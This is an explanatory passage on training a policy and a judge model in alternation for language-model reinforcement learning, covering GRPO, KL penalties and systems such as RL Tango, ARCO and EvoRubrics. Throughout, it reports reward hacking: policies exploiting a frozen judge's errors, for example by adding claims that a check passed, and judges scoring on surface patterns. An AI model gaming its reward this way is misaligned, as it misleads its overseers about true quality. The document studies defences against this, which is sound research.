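# Training a judge and a policy in alternation, and how each can exploit the other while it is frozen

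## What does it mean to train a judge and a policy in turns?

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. In chess, the rules supply the reward. No such rules exist for a written explanation or a proof in ordinary prose, so developers of language models often have a second trained model read each output and score it. The model that produces the outputs is called the policy, and the model whose output becomes the reward is called the judge. Papers also call the policy a generator, solver, actor or prover, and the judge a reward model, verifier, critic or discriminator. In some recent systems, the judge consists of a rubric writer, which lists grading criteria for a question, and a scorer, which applies them.

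In maths, for example, the policy receives a problem and writes a solution, and the judge reads both and returns a score. During a policy phase, training changes the policy's weights (the numbers inside the network that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring solutions become more likely. The judge is frozen, meaning that it still scores solutions but its weights do not change. During a judge phase, the policy is frozen. It still writes solutions, and training changes the judge's weights so that it grades them better. One policy phase and one judge phase make a cycle.

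The score is only an estimate of true quality, which here means that the answer is right and the steps are valid. A policy can raise the score without raising true quality, for instance by ending every solution with a sentence claiming that the result has passed a check. This is called reward hacking, and it is called overoptimisation when true quality falls while the score keeps climbing. An answer key or a competent human marker would expose the trick. Labels from such sources, which neither the policy nor the judge produced, are outside labels.

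### How a score becomes an update

The simplest judge returns a single number and learns from comparisons. Someone reads two solutions to the same problem, A and B, and marks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for turning pairwise results into ratings, converts the judge's two scores into a predicted probability that A wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

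The loss for that pair is −log P(the preferred solution wins). If the judge gave the preferred solution a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the predicted probability is about 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training on this loss raises the preferred solution's score relative to the other's, with a large adjustment when the judge has the order wrong and very little when it already has the order right by a wide margin.

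The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a single score means nothing by itself, and adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. For this reason Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, rescaled the judge's output to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy on it. They also assumed a 10% chance that the human picks at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is clearly better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used the raw score as the policy's reward and conceded that they had no good reason to do so except precedent and simplicity.

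Most systems add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning:

total reward = score − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the reference, and so to the kind of answer on which the judge is reliable. Its strength depends on λ. Bai and colleagues set λ at 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 off the reward. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 raises the chance that one of two otherwise equal answers is preferred from 50% to about 52.5%. They suspected they could have dropped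 the penalty altogether.

A policy also needs to know whether a score is good *for this problem*, because hard problems bring low scores whatever one writes. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard algorithm, trains a further network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them all, and each answer receives an advantage:

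advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four solutions score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.32, so the advantages are roughly 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The update makes the words of the first two solutions more likely and those of the last two less likely, with a cap on how far one update can move each probability. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and put the KL penalty (coefficient 0.04) in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

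Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a judge's small errors. Scores of 0.59, 0.57, 0.53 and 0.51 produce the same four advantages as before. If the four solutions are equally good but the judge scores one layout slightly higher, training pushes the policy towards that layout as strongly as it would towards correct mathematics. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in image generation, where the magnified differences encourage models to overfit to minor variations.

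### Why a judge trained once goes stale

A judge learns to grade from a particular collection of solutions. If a weak policy wrote them, most of the mistakes might be arithmetic slips. After a few hundred updates, the policy may no longer make those slips, and its remaining errors may be missed cases in proofs or plausible but false lemmas, which the judge wasn't trained to catch. This distribution shift is worse than ordinary drift because the policy phase trains the policy towards whatever the judge scores highest, and the highest-scoring unfamiliar answers include ones the judge overrates.

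*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) compared a judge frozen throughout training with one that kept learning alongside the policy. The frozen judge's error rate, counting wrong solutions passed and right ones failed, rose as the policy improved, even though the judge's weights did not change. The error rate of the jointly trained judge fell markedly. The policy trained against the frozen judge also did worse on all five benchmarks. The frozen judge's rising error rate does not show that the policy was exploiting the judge, since better solutions may be harder to grade.

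The remedy is to retrain the judge on on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* describes a compact version called iterative GRPO. After a policy phase, the judge continues training from its old weights on a mix of the policy's recent answers and 10% historical data. The current policy then becomes the reference model for the next phase. This loosens the KL penalty, which now limits how far the policy moves within one cycle but not how far it moves over many cycles.

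### From adversarial networks to language models

The alternation is older than language-model training. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, paired a generator, which turns random noise into an image, with a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image came from the training data and not from the generator. Both play for one quantity:

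V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images

The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues alternated k discriminator steps with one generator step, using k = 1 in their experiments, because training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting. They derived the best possible discriminator for a frozen generator, p(data) / (p(data) + p(generated)), where the two p's are the image's probabilities under the real data and under the generator. When the generator reproduces the data perfectly, this equals one half everywhere, so the discriminator can do no better than guess.

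"Generative Adversarial Nets" also warns that a generator trained for too long without an update to the discriminator can collapse, mapping many noise inputs to the same output. The paper calls this "the Helvetica scenario", and it is an early description of how a policy can exploit a frozen judge.

Christiano and colleagues used human preferences in place of the discriminator's real-or-generated label. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one, a reward predictor learned from those choices, and the agent learned from the predictor. These three processes ran asynchronously rather than in turns. With 700 comparisons, the robot agents nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. In one control experiment, they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, so the predictor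 became stale as the agent changed, and results were poor. On Pong, the predictor sometimes captured only part of the true reward, and the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced rallies that repeated without end.

Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to language assistants as "iterated online" training, repeating the cycle roughly every week. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best current policies. The team added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new judges and policies on the mixture, rather than continuing to train the existing ones. They collected data this way because the judge was least reliable at high scores, where it had few examples, and a policy trained to score well would supply more of them. Since reinforcement learning also makes a policy's answers less varied, they deployed several snapshots at once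 to keep the data diverse. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained on a fixed dataset.

In all this work, people or real images supplied the labels. From 2025 onwards, many loops did without people. *RL Tango* (2025) alternates a set number of policy steps with a set number of judge steps on maths problems with known answers. That August, the survey *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) gave the joint evolution of generator and verifier its own heading. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), from February, lists several methods that train generation and verification together in the same step instead of alternating. *V1* (2026), from March, uses a judge that grades solutions in pairs. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026), from April, applies a learned reward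 to agents in interactive environments. Wang and colleagues' survey, from the same month, treats co-evolution as one of three main families of defence against reward hacking. *EvoLM* (2026), from May, alternates between a policy and a rubric writer. These are research papers, so they are weak evidence about what large developers run on their flagship models.

The judge and the policy need to keep up with each other, but a changing reward is awkward to learn from. Christiano and colleagues chose their algorithms partly for tolerance of a changing reward, and had to adjust one of them to keep the agent exploring. Freezing the judge means that the same solution earns the same score, or at least the same expected score, throughout the phase. But the judge's errors are frozen too, so the policy has the whole phase to find them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reproduces a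 case in which researchers froze a fully trained judge and trained a new Atari agent against it from scratch; the judge's score rose while the real game score plummeted. The judge can likewise exploit patterns in a frozen policy's output. If the policy's wrong solutions happen to run long, the judge can learn to give long solutions lower scores and look accurate without checking any mathematics.

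### Adversarial, accuracy-trained and self-labelled judges

Papers use "co-evolution" for training loops that teach the judge quite different things. The difference is in how each loop treats an entirely correct solution from the policy.

An adversarial judge trains against the policy. In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator learns to identify generated images, however good they are. In maths, the equivalent judge would learn to tell textbook solutions from the policy's, and its loss would rise if it mistook a flawless policy solution for a textbook one. *Can machines reason non-verbally?* (2026) formulates joint training of a generator and verifier as a min-max game of this kind, in which the verifier learns to separate correct solutions from generated ones. Wang and colleagues describe APO, a method that trains a reward model against a language model in alternating min-max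 rounds, without new human annotation at every step.

A judge trained for accuracy is rewarded for passing a flawless solution, because its target is an outside label. In *RL Tango* the label comes from known answers, and in *V1* it can come from running a program against test cases. The human comparisons used by Christiano and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues are also outside labels, though people can be wrong about which answer is better. The policy and the judge are not opponents in such a loop, and the judge would lose no reward if the policy solved every problem.

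A self-labelled judge has no such target, because the loop itself produces the labels. A correct solution counts as good only if the loop labels it good. Wang and colleagues describe self-rewarding systems in which one model writes answers, grades them, and then trains on its own grades. *EvoLM* builds the preference pairs for its rubric writer from the policy's outputs. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) starts from prompts, without reference answers or external rubrics, and uses Qwen3-8B as both policy and rubric writer. The two roles train in alternating phases but share weights, so an update to the rubric writer also changes the policy. Only the separate, smaller model that applies the rubrics can strictly be called frozen.

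## How does one full cycle work, and what has to be decided?

The same outline applies to loops whose judges learn from very different labels. In the pseudocode below, each cycle has N_p policy updates and N_j judge updates, and the policy writes M answers to each question.

```
start with a policy and a judge
repeat until results on held-out questions stop improving:

    repeat N_p times:            # policy phase: the judge is frozen
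        draw a batch of questions
        the policy writes M answers to each question
        the judge scores every answer
        update the policy towards its higher-scoring answers

    repeat N_j times:            # judge phase: the policy is frozen
        draw a batch of questions
        the policy writes answers to them
        the judge assesses the answers
        obtain labels
        update the judge towards the labels
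```

The policy writes new answers in both phases, so the judge always learns from on-policy data. The largest decision is how to obtain labels, because the labels determine what the judge learns to reward.

### A worked example with an answer key

*RL Tango*, from researchers at MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, covers every step of this outline. The policy is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths. The judge is Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model from the same family. It is weaker at maths but can read longer texts, which it needs to do because it reads the question together with a whole solution. Each cycle updates the policy three times and the judge once, because the policy learned more slowly.

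In the policy phase, the policy writes five solutions to each question and divides each one into marked steps. The outcome reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it does not. The judge then writes a short assessment of every step, ending in "correct" or "incorrect", and gives an overall verdict. In a solution with K steps, each step earns +1/K if judged correct and −1/K if judged incorrect. If every step is judged correct, the step rewards add up to 1, regardless of the solution's length.

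The outcome rewards and the step rewards each become an advantage, and a weight α blends the two:

advantage = (1 − α) × outcome advantage + α × step advantage

The outcome advantage is the GRPO formula applied to the five outcome rewards. If one solution in five is right, it gets an advantage of 2 and the wrong ones get −0.5. For the step advantage, the algorithm normalises all the step rewards in the group, and each word then receives the sum for its own step and every later step. Suppose the judge marks the four steps of a wrong solution correct, correct, incorrect and incorrect, and their rewards normalise to +1, +1, −1 and −1. The step advantages are then 0, −1, −2 and −1. The second step gets a negative value, although the judge marked it correct, because two incorrect steps follow it.

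With α at 0.1, the blended advantages for the four steps are −0.45, −0.55, −0.65 and −0.55, so training pushes hardest against the third step, where the solution went wrong. With α at 0.001, all four are within 0.002 of −0.5, and the judge has almost no influence. *RL Tango* decays α exponentially from 0.1 to 0.001 to limit reward hacking late in training. If the decay runs evenly over the 200 policy updates, α halves about every 30 updates. By the end, the method is close to ordinary training on an answer key, so its results are weak evidence about loops in which the judge supplies the whole reward.

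Dividing by K is meant to stop the policy from gaining by changing the number of steps, but the normalisation partly restores that effect. Take two solutions, one with 4 steps and one with 10, in which the judge marks every step incorrect. Each earns −1 in total. The average step reward is −2/14, or about −0.14, and the formula subtracts it once per step. Before division by the standard deviation, the step advantage at the opening words is about −0.43 for the short solution and +0.43 for the long one, even though both failed. With α at 0.1 or below the effect is small, but it would need monitoring in a system that gave the judge more weight.

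In the judge phase, the policy writes one solution to each question and the judge writes several assessments of it, because GRPO needs a group of outputs from the model it is training. An assessment earns 1 if its overall verdict agrees with the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for following the required format. *RL Tango* also gives extra weight to either correct or incorrect solutions, whichever are rarer in the batch, because without this weighting the judge soon called every solution incorrect.

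The judge is trained without labels for which steps are right. It learns to grade steps only because careful step-by-step checking tends to produce a correct final verdict, but it can also reach a correct verdict through faulty checking. One problem in the paper's appendix is to find how many integers n make a certain square root a real number. The policy answers 1,000, and the judge correctly rejects this. But the judge also wrongly objects to counting n = 1, and it puts the remaining range at 899 integers. The right total is 901. The judge would still have earned the full reward for its verdict, despite the error in its working.

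### How much the example gained

With GRPO, the policy averaged 37.0% over five maths benchmarks when trained on the answer key alone, and 46.1% when trained with the judge. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar gains, from 37.2% to 46.7% and from 37.1% to 46.9%. All runs started from the same policy and used the same data.

The average weights all five benchmarks equally, though three of them are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise from 10% to 20% means the policy solved three more. On AIME 2024, it solved two more. AMC 2023 scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests that it has 40 problems and that the policy solved six more. These eleven problems account for about 70% of the rise in the average. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 has a sampling error of about 9 points.

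MATH-500 is better evidence because it has 500 problems. Accuracy rose from 74.6% to 81.4%, or 34 more problems solved. The sampling error on that difference is about 2.6 points if we treat the two results as independent. So the improvement is probably real, though the doubling on AIME 2025 is a poor guide to its size.

*RL Tango* also reports that the policy needed only 60 updates to match what training on the answer key alone reached in 200. Including 20 judge updates and a warm-up of 40 updates, the total is 120. The judge must also write an assessment of every solution for each policy update. The saving in computation is therefore smaller than the ratio of 60 to 200 suggests.

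The judge improved too. It averaged 43.9 on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which annotators have marked the errors, against 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family. The score combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, which is ten times larger, averaged 45.5, but the trained judge beat it on the two hardest subsets.

### Freezing one side

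*RL Tango* adds an experiment on a toy task to test whether *retraining* the judge matters. Comparing a policy trained with a judge to one trained without cannot settle this, since a good frozen judge might have helped as much. The task is last-letter concatenation, so given "river stone lamp", the model must answer "rep". A program can check every step, so the true quality of both the solution and the judge's assessment is known throughout. The policy and the judge were both copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on lists of two to ten words and tested on lists of up to twelve.

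When the policy and the judge were both trained, the policy reached its best accuracy, and the judge kept improving at grading both steps and final answers. When the policy was frozen, the judge improved at first and then levelled off because it had learned what it could from that policy's solutions.

With the judge frozen, the policy made no progress for the first 20 updates, because the judge's inaccurate step assessments pushed it in the wrong direction. It began to improve as α decayed and the answer key counted for more, but it ended up worse than a policy trained without a judge. The frozen judge was weak, a 1.5-billion-weight model prepared with a few dozen updates, so the experiment doesn't show that a competent frozen judge would do harm or that it would do worse than one that keeps training.

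### Systems that chose differently

Five other systems from 2026 make different choices at almost every point.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on questions that need several look-ups, such as when the university that employed a given professor was founded. At each step, the agent either searches or submits an answer. The judge writes three criteria for that step and scores the step against them.

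*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) deals with medical questions. Its judge combines a trained rubric writer with a frozen scorer, the large model DeepSeek-V3.2.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) give the judge example answers but no correctness labels. They test the method on arithmetic, coding, chemistry and scientific writing.

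*LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that searches legal databases and predicts the charge, the law articles and the prison term in a court case. *SkillRubric* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that solve visual problems with tools such as image editors and search engines. Both are borderline cases of judge training, because the judge is a fixed model that applies written rubrics, and the rubrics change between rounds but the judge's weights do not.

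| System | Judge's labels | When the judge changes | Models | Warm start | What restrains the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Tango* | Answer key | After every 3 policy updates | Two | Imitation for the policy; 40 updates for the judge | KL penalty |
| Tian and colleagues | Answer key | At every update, on the policy's batch | Two, usually from the same base | Imitation for both | KL penalty on the rubric text |
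| Ding and colleagues | Qualities of its own rubrics; pre-built rubrics | At every update, on the policy's batch | One base with two adapters | Imitation | KL penalty; pre-built rubrics |
| Bou and colleagues | Reference answers | At every update, unless already too accurate | Two, of independent size | A period of unrestricted judge updates | Limit on its accuracy |
| Yang and colleagues | Known court outcomes | After each round of policy training | Trained policy, fixed scorer | Imitation; rubrics from early attempts | Test on held-out pairs |
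| Jiang and colleagues | Fixed verdicts on the outcome | After a set number of policy updates | Trained policy, fixed scorer | Imitation; rubrics from other models' attempts | Must agree better with the verdicts |

### Where the judge's labels come from

An answer key is the simplest source, but it labels only the end of an attempt. Tian and colleagues spread that label over the steps with a loss that makes the step scores add up to the outcome:

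loss = (sum of step scores − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the submitted answer exactly matches the key and 0 otherwise. The loss requires only that the step scores add up to the outcome, so for a successful attempt with three steps, the scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 satisfy it as well as −0.5, 0.5 and 1 do.

This weakness shows up in the trained judge. On the final step, submitting an answer, a random successful attempt outscored a random failed one 82% to 87% of the time, where chance is 50%. For searches, the figure was only 58% to 65%. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss, since the outcome bears most directly on the last step. The last step may also be easier to grade because it includes the proposed answer. Either way, the judge's scores are least informative for the early searches, where step-by-step feedback would help most.

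The agent nevertheless had the highest exact-match accuracy in all six combinations of dataset and base model. It beat the best competing method by 0.8 to 2.8 points, or 4 to 14 questions out of 500. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint that did best on the same questions they used for the comparison, which inflates all the scores somewhat. None of their ablations freezes only the judge, so the results don't isolate the benefit of retraining it.

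Preferences can replace an answer key. Christiano et al. and Bai et al. used human comparisons, which cost money in every cycle. Yang et al. build preferences from known case outcomes instead. An attempt with the right charge, law articles and sentence ranks above one with only the sentence wrong, which ranks above one with the wrong charge or articles. A strong language model compares a better and a worse attempt at the same case and proposes criteria for what made the better one's searches useful. For instance, if the attempts differ only in the sentence, the criteria concern how to search for sentencing rules. Each combination of the four legal databases and three kinds of comparison has its own rubric, for a total of twelve.

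With demonstrations, nobody has to label the policy's answers. Bou and colleagues train the judge to classify each answer as coming from a reference set or from the policy, and the policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to "reference". The judge is given the question and the final answer, but not the policy's reasoning. This is an adversarial judge, as in generative adversarial networks, so one might expect it to give correct answers low scores merely because the policy wrote them.

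For questions with a single right answer, an ideal judge would give GRPO the same advantages as an answer key, even though the judge's scores change as the policy improves. Suppose the policy gives the right answer with probability p, and the judge sees equal numbers of reference and generated answers. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the best possible discriminator then gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + p) and any wrong answer 0. The reward for a right answer is therefore 0.83 if the policy is right a fifth of the time and 0.5 if it is always right. GRPO divides out the scale of the rewards within each group, so this drop does not affect the advantages.

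Real judges have to learn from examples which answers are right, and in this system they must give each verdict in a single word, without writing out any reasoning first. On multiplying two four-digit numbers, training with judges of 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights matched training on exact correctness. On a harder task, editing a program so that an arithmetic expression hits a target number, training with a 32-billion-weight judge overtook training with the exact reward after 4,000 updates. Bou and colleagues trained their method for longer than the baselines because the judge has to learn the reward during training. These results suggest that the judge can eventually replace the answer key on these tasks, but that doing so takes more training.

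The method matters more where no answer key exists, but the evidence in those cases is harder to interpret. Given the title of a grant proposal to the US National Institutes of Health, the trained policy wrote an abstract. Scientists and language models found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than those written by leading commercial models. This measure is close to what the policy was trained to maximise, and it doesn't show that the proposed research was any better.

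According to Bou and colleagues, several related systems keep some outside check on correctness. VARL, for example, multiplies the discriminator's score by the output of an exact verifier, so a wrong answer gets no reward however convincing it looks. RARO, like Bou and colleagues' method, relies only on demonstrations, but its reported accuracy is lower than that of training on exact rewards.

The policy's own outputs are the easiest source of labels to get and the least secure. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains a model to write research reports and to choose the rubrics for grading them. A rubric gets a higher reward when the reports written under it reach conclusions that agree with one another, so it is still rewarded if every report makes the same mistake. *EvoLM* also takes its labels from the policy's own outputs.

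Ding and colleagues mix internal and external sources. The policy writes several answers and the rubric writer several rubrics, and the frozen scorer applies every rubric to every answer. An answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- the spread of its scores across the answers
- the variety of its criteria
- its similarity to a pre-built rubric for the question
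- how much the policy's answers improve, by the pre-built rubric, after the policy revises them with the new rubric in hand

The paper calls this adversarial, but better answers do not in themselves reduce the rubric writer's reward. It loses reward when the answers become equally good, because the spread then falls to zero. That creates some pressure to find distinctions between answers whether or not they matter, which the pre-built rubrics are there to counter.

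On difficult questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the 4-billion-weight policy earned 22.5% of the available points before training, 27.8% after training on fixed pre-built rubrics, and 36.6% after training on evolving rubrics. A version with a frozen rubric writer scored between the last two. DeepSeek-V3.2 did the scoring in both training and testing, so a policy that had learned its quirks would also score higher on the test. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once.

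They also tried removing the pre-built rubrics from training. The rubric writer was then rewarded for spread, variety, and how much a revision guided by a rubric raised the score under that same rubric. The last of these is circular. The policy still reached 34.0% on HealthBench, but on a second medical benchmark not used in training it scored 41.7%, compared with 56.0% for the untrained model and 60.5% for the version trained with pre-built rubrics.

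### When to switch

At one extreme, both models update on every batch. Ding and colleagues collect the answers, rubrics and scores, then update the policy, then the rubric writer. Tian and colleagues do the same with the agent's attempts. Each model is frozen only while the system gathers one batch and computes its rewards. The argument for updating this often is that a judge updated once per pass through the data falls behind a policy that changes with every batch.

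Yang and colleagues, near the other extreme, run a full round of reinforcement learning against a fixed set of rubrics, then collect new attempts from the improved policy before rebuilding the rubrics. In their judge phase, a strong language model compares many pairs of attempts, and they merge its suggestions and test them on held-out pairs. Repeating this after every update would take a lot of computation. None of the six systems trains each side until it stops improving before switching. Goodfellow and colleagues had already rejected that approach for their discriminator as slow and prone to overfitting.

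Jiang and colleagues give another reason for taking turns. Their system maintains written guidance for the agent and rubrics for the judge. If both changed at once, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from better behaviour or easier grading. So they change the guidance first and test it with the policy's weights frozen, comparing attempts made under the old and new guidance. After further policy training, they score the same attempts with the old and new rubrics, so any difference in score must come from the rubrics.

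The schedule can also depend on how well the judge performs. In an adversarial loop, a judge that recognizes every generated answer will score them all near zero, which leaves the policy little to learn from. Bou and colleagues therefore skip the judge's update when its recent accuracy exceeds a threshold, but they limit the number of consecutive skips so that the judge doesn't become outdated. A judge trained for accuracy doesn't need these skips, because correct solutions still score well however good it becomes.

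In their grant-writing experiment, they also soften the boundary between frozen and updated. They keep two copies of the judge. One trains, and the other supplies the rewards and moves a fraction τ of the way towards the first after each update:

reward copy = (1 − τ) × reward copy + τ × training copy

If τ were 0.1, the reward copy would absorb about half of a sudden change in the training copy over seven updates. The policy's reward would then change gradually instead of jumping. The judge also trains on a sample of the policy's older answers, so that it can still detect tricks it was trained to detect earlier.

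None of these papers compares switching speeds with everything else held equal, so their choices reflect cost and judgement more than measurement.

### One model or two

Sharing weights between the judge and the policy saves memory. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* uses a single set of weights for both roles, on the reasoning that writing a report and grading one draw on many of the same abilities. In Ding and colleagues' method, the roles share only a base model, which stays fixed. Each role has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights, with one trained to answer and the other to write rubrics. Training one adapter leaves the other unchanged, so either role can be frozen while the other trains. They warn that two roles built on one base may still share its biases and amplify them, and a judge cannot correct a blind spot it shares with the policy.

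If the judge and policy are separate models, they can differ in size. Tian and colleagues kept the policy at 4 billion weights and varied the judge from 0.6 to 8 billion. Accuracy stayed between 42.0% and 42.8%, a difference of four questions, and the smallest judge tied for the best result. They suggest that a small judge may keep up more easily with a changing policy.

Bou and colleagues found the opposite, with larger judges producing better policies. The difference may come from the labels. The judge in *ARCO* learns from attempts already marked right or wrong by the answer key, while an adversarial judge has to work out from examples alone what makes an answer correct, which is probably harder for the model. The two teams also used different tasks, so this explanation is untested.

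### Warm starts, and when to trust the judge

An untrained judge gives bad feedback, as the last-letter experiment showed, so most systems prepare both the judge and the policy before the loop begins. In *RL Tango*, the policy first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate step-by-step solutions from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The judge had no such examples, so it trained for 40 updates on the policy's solutions before its assessments were used to train the policy.

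Tian and colleagues prepared both the judge and the agent by imitation. They deliberately chose a mediocre model, gpt-4o-mini, to produce the example attempts, because a near-perfect one would have made hardly any mistakes for the judge to learn to penalise. A stronger model, gpt-5.4, wrote the rubrics and scores for the judge to imitate. The agent imitated only the successful attempts.

During training, the judge's influence on the policy grows in *ARCO* and shrinks in *RL Tango*. *ARCO* uses a "sparse-to-dense" schedule. For the first few passes through the data, the policy learns only from the answer key while the judge trains alongside it. After that, the policy learns only from the judge's step scores, and the answer key affects it only through the judge's training. In *RL Tango*, the judge has the most influence at the beginning and almost none at the end.

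Waiting protects the policy from a judge that isn't ready yet, while phasing the judge out protects against a policy that has had time to learn the judge's weaknesses. Nobody has compared the two schedules on the same task. The sparse-to-dense schedule leaves the policy more exposed to the judge's errors late in training, when the policy is most capable of exploiting them, and relies on continual retraining to limit those errors.

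### What holds each side in place

In the table, every trained judge that writes text has a KL penalty, and so does the policy it trains. Tian and colleagues explain that their rubric writer and step scorer share most of their weights, so without a penalty the rubrics could turn into meaningless strings of words that happen to produce convenient scores. The penalty keeps the wording close to that of the rubrics the model wrote after its warm start, but leaves the scores free to change. The rubrics stay readable, though they can still reward the wrong thing. Bou and colleagues describe a KL penalty only for the policy. Their judge outputs a single letter, so it has no text to corrupt.

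When the rubrics are plain text and the scorer is fixed, a test can replace a penalty. Jiang and colleagues accept a new rubric only if it agrees better than the old one with a fixed verdict on whether each attempt succeeded. They also check that the improvement doesn't come simply from relaxing every criterion. A rubric is too lenient if it passes attempts that fail the task, and too strict if it fails attempts that succeed. Yang and colleagues keep only the criteria that consistently favour the better attempt in held-out pairs. Both tests depend on outcome labels, so a loop that has only its own outputs could not use either.

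### What companies have published

Four of these systems come partly or wholly from companies. Bou and colleagues work at Edison Scientific, a San Francisco firm, and have released their code. *SkillRubric* has several authors at WeChat, part of the Chinese company Tencent, and *EvoRubrics* has one at GRGBanking Equipment. *RL Tango* comes partly from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which the university and IBM run jointly. All four papers present research methods, and these affiliations are not evidence that the companies train their products this way.

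Bai and colleagues ran a weekly cycle for crowdworkers at Anthropic over an extended period in 2022, so their account is closer to working practice. Their cycle differs from the newer loops in most of the choices above, including its use of human labels.

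## How does a better judge make a better policy?

In most loops, the judge affects the policy only through the scores it gives to the policy's own answers. If retraining the judge leaves those scores unchanged, the policy gains nothing, even if the judge does better on other tests. A retrained judge can help by ranking more of the policy's answers correctly, separating answers that used to tie, or locating the good and bad steps within an answer. If the judge and the policy share weights, training the judge also changes the policy directly.

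### Fewer errors on the policy's own answers

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges trained on different data. A public reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences as the gold judge. One judge was trained only on pairs of answers written by the policy, Pythia-2.8B, another only on UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers from other models, and three on mixtures of the two. In the table, accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge puts in the same order as the gold judge, so guessing would give 50%. The last column, reward variance, measures how widely a judge's scores spread over the policy's answers to the same question.

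| Judge | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% policy answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Gold judge | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Gold judge with compressed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

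Judges that learned more from the policy's answers graded those answers better and, in general, graded other models' answers worse. A benchmark built from other models' answers would therefore rank the five trained judges in almost the reverse order of how well they grade the policy. The 75% mixture loses almost nothing on the policy's answers and gains 10 points on the others, which is a reason to keep some older data in the judge phase.

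Judges that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Razin and colleagues trained each judge only once, on the initial policy's answers, so their experiment supports using on-policy data but doesn't include a second cycle.

### Wider gaps between similar answers

Suppose a question asks for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The answer is 144, from a square with sides of 12. Before training, the rubric writer in *EvoLM* divides the marks equally among five criteria, including whether the solution calculates the maximum area correctly. After training, it puts 80% of the marks on a single criterion that states the answer.

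Suppose the policy writes four solutions by the same method, but two contain a slip and give the answer 140. A weak scorer that cannot work out the area itself might mark all four as meeting every criterion in the old rubric. With the new rubric, it only has to check whether the answer is 144.

| | Solution A (144) | Solution B (144) | Solution C (140) | Solution D (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the judge update | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
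| Advantage before | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score after the judge update | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantage after | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Before the judge update, every score equals the group mean, so GRPO gets no gradient from this question. After the update, the policy learns to favour the correct solutions. If the rubric writer had made the same mistake and required 140, the advantages would be equally large with the signs reversed, so a wider spread of scores helps only if the judge ranks the answers correctly.

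*EvoLM* discards groups in which all the scores are equal and keeps sampling until it has 64 questions that each have differing scores. A judge that gives many ties therefore wastes computation, and the policy learns nothing from the tied questions.

Razin and colleagues worked out how much spread matters in general. For one question, the reward variance is

variance = average of (score − mean score)² over the policy's answers

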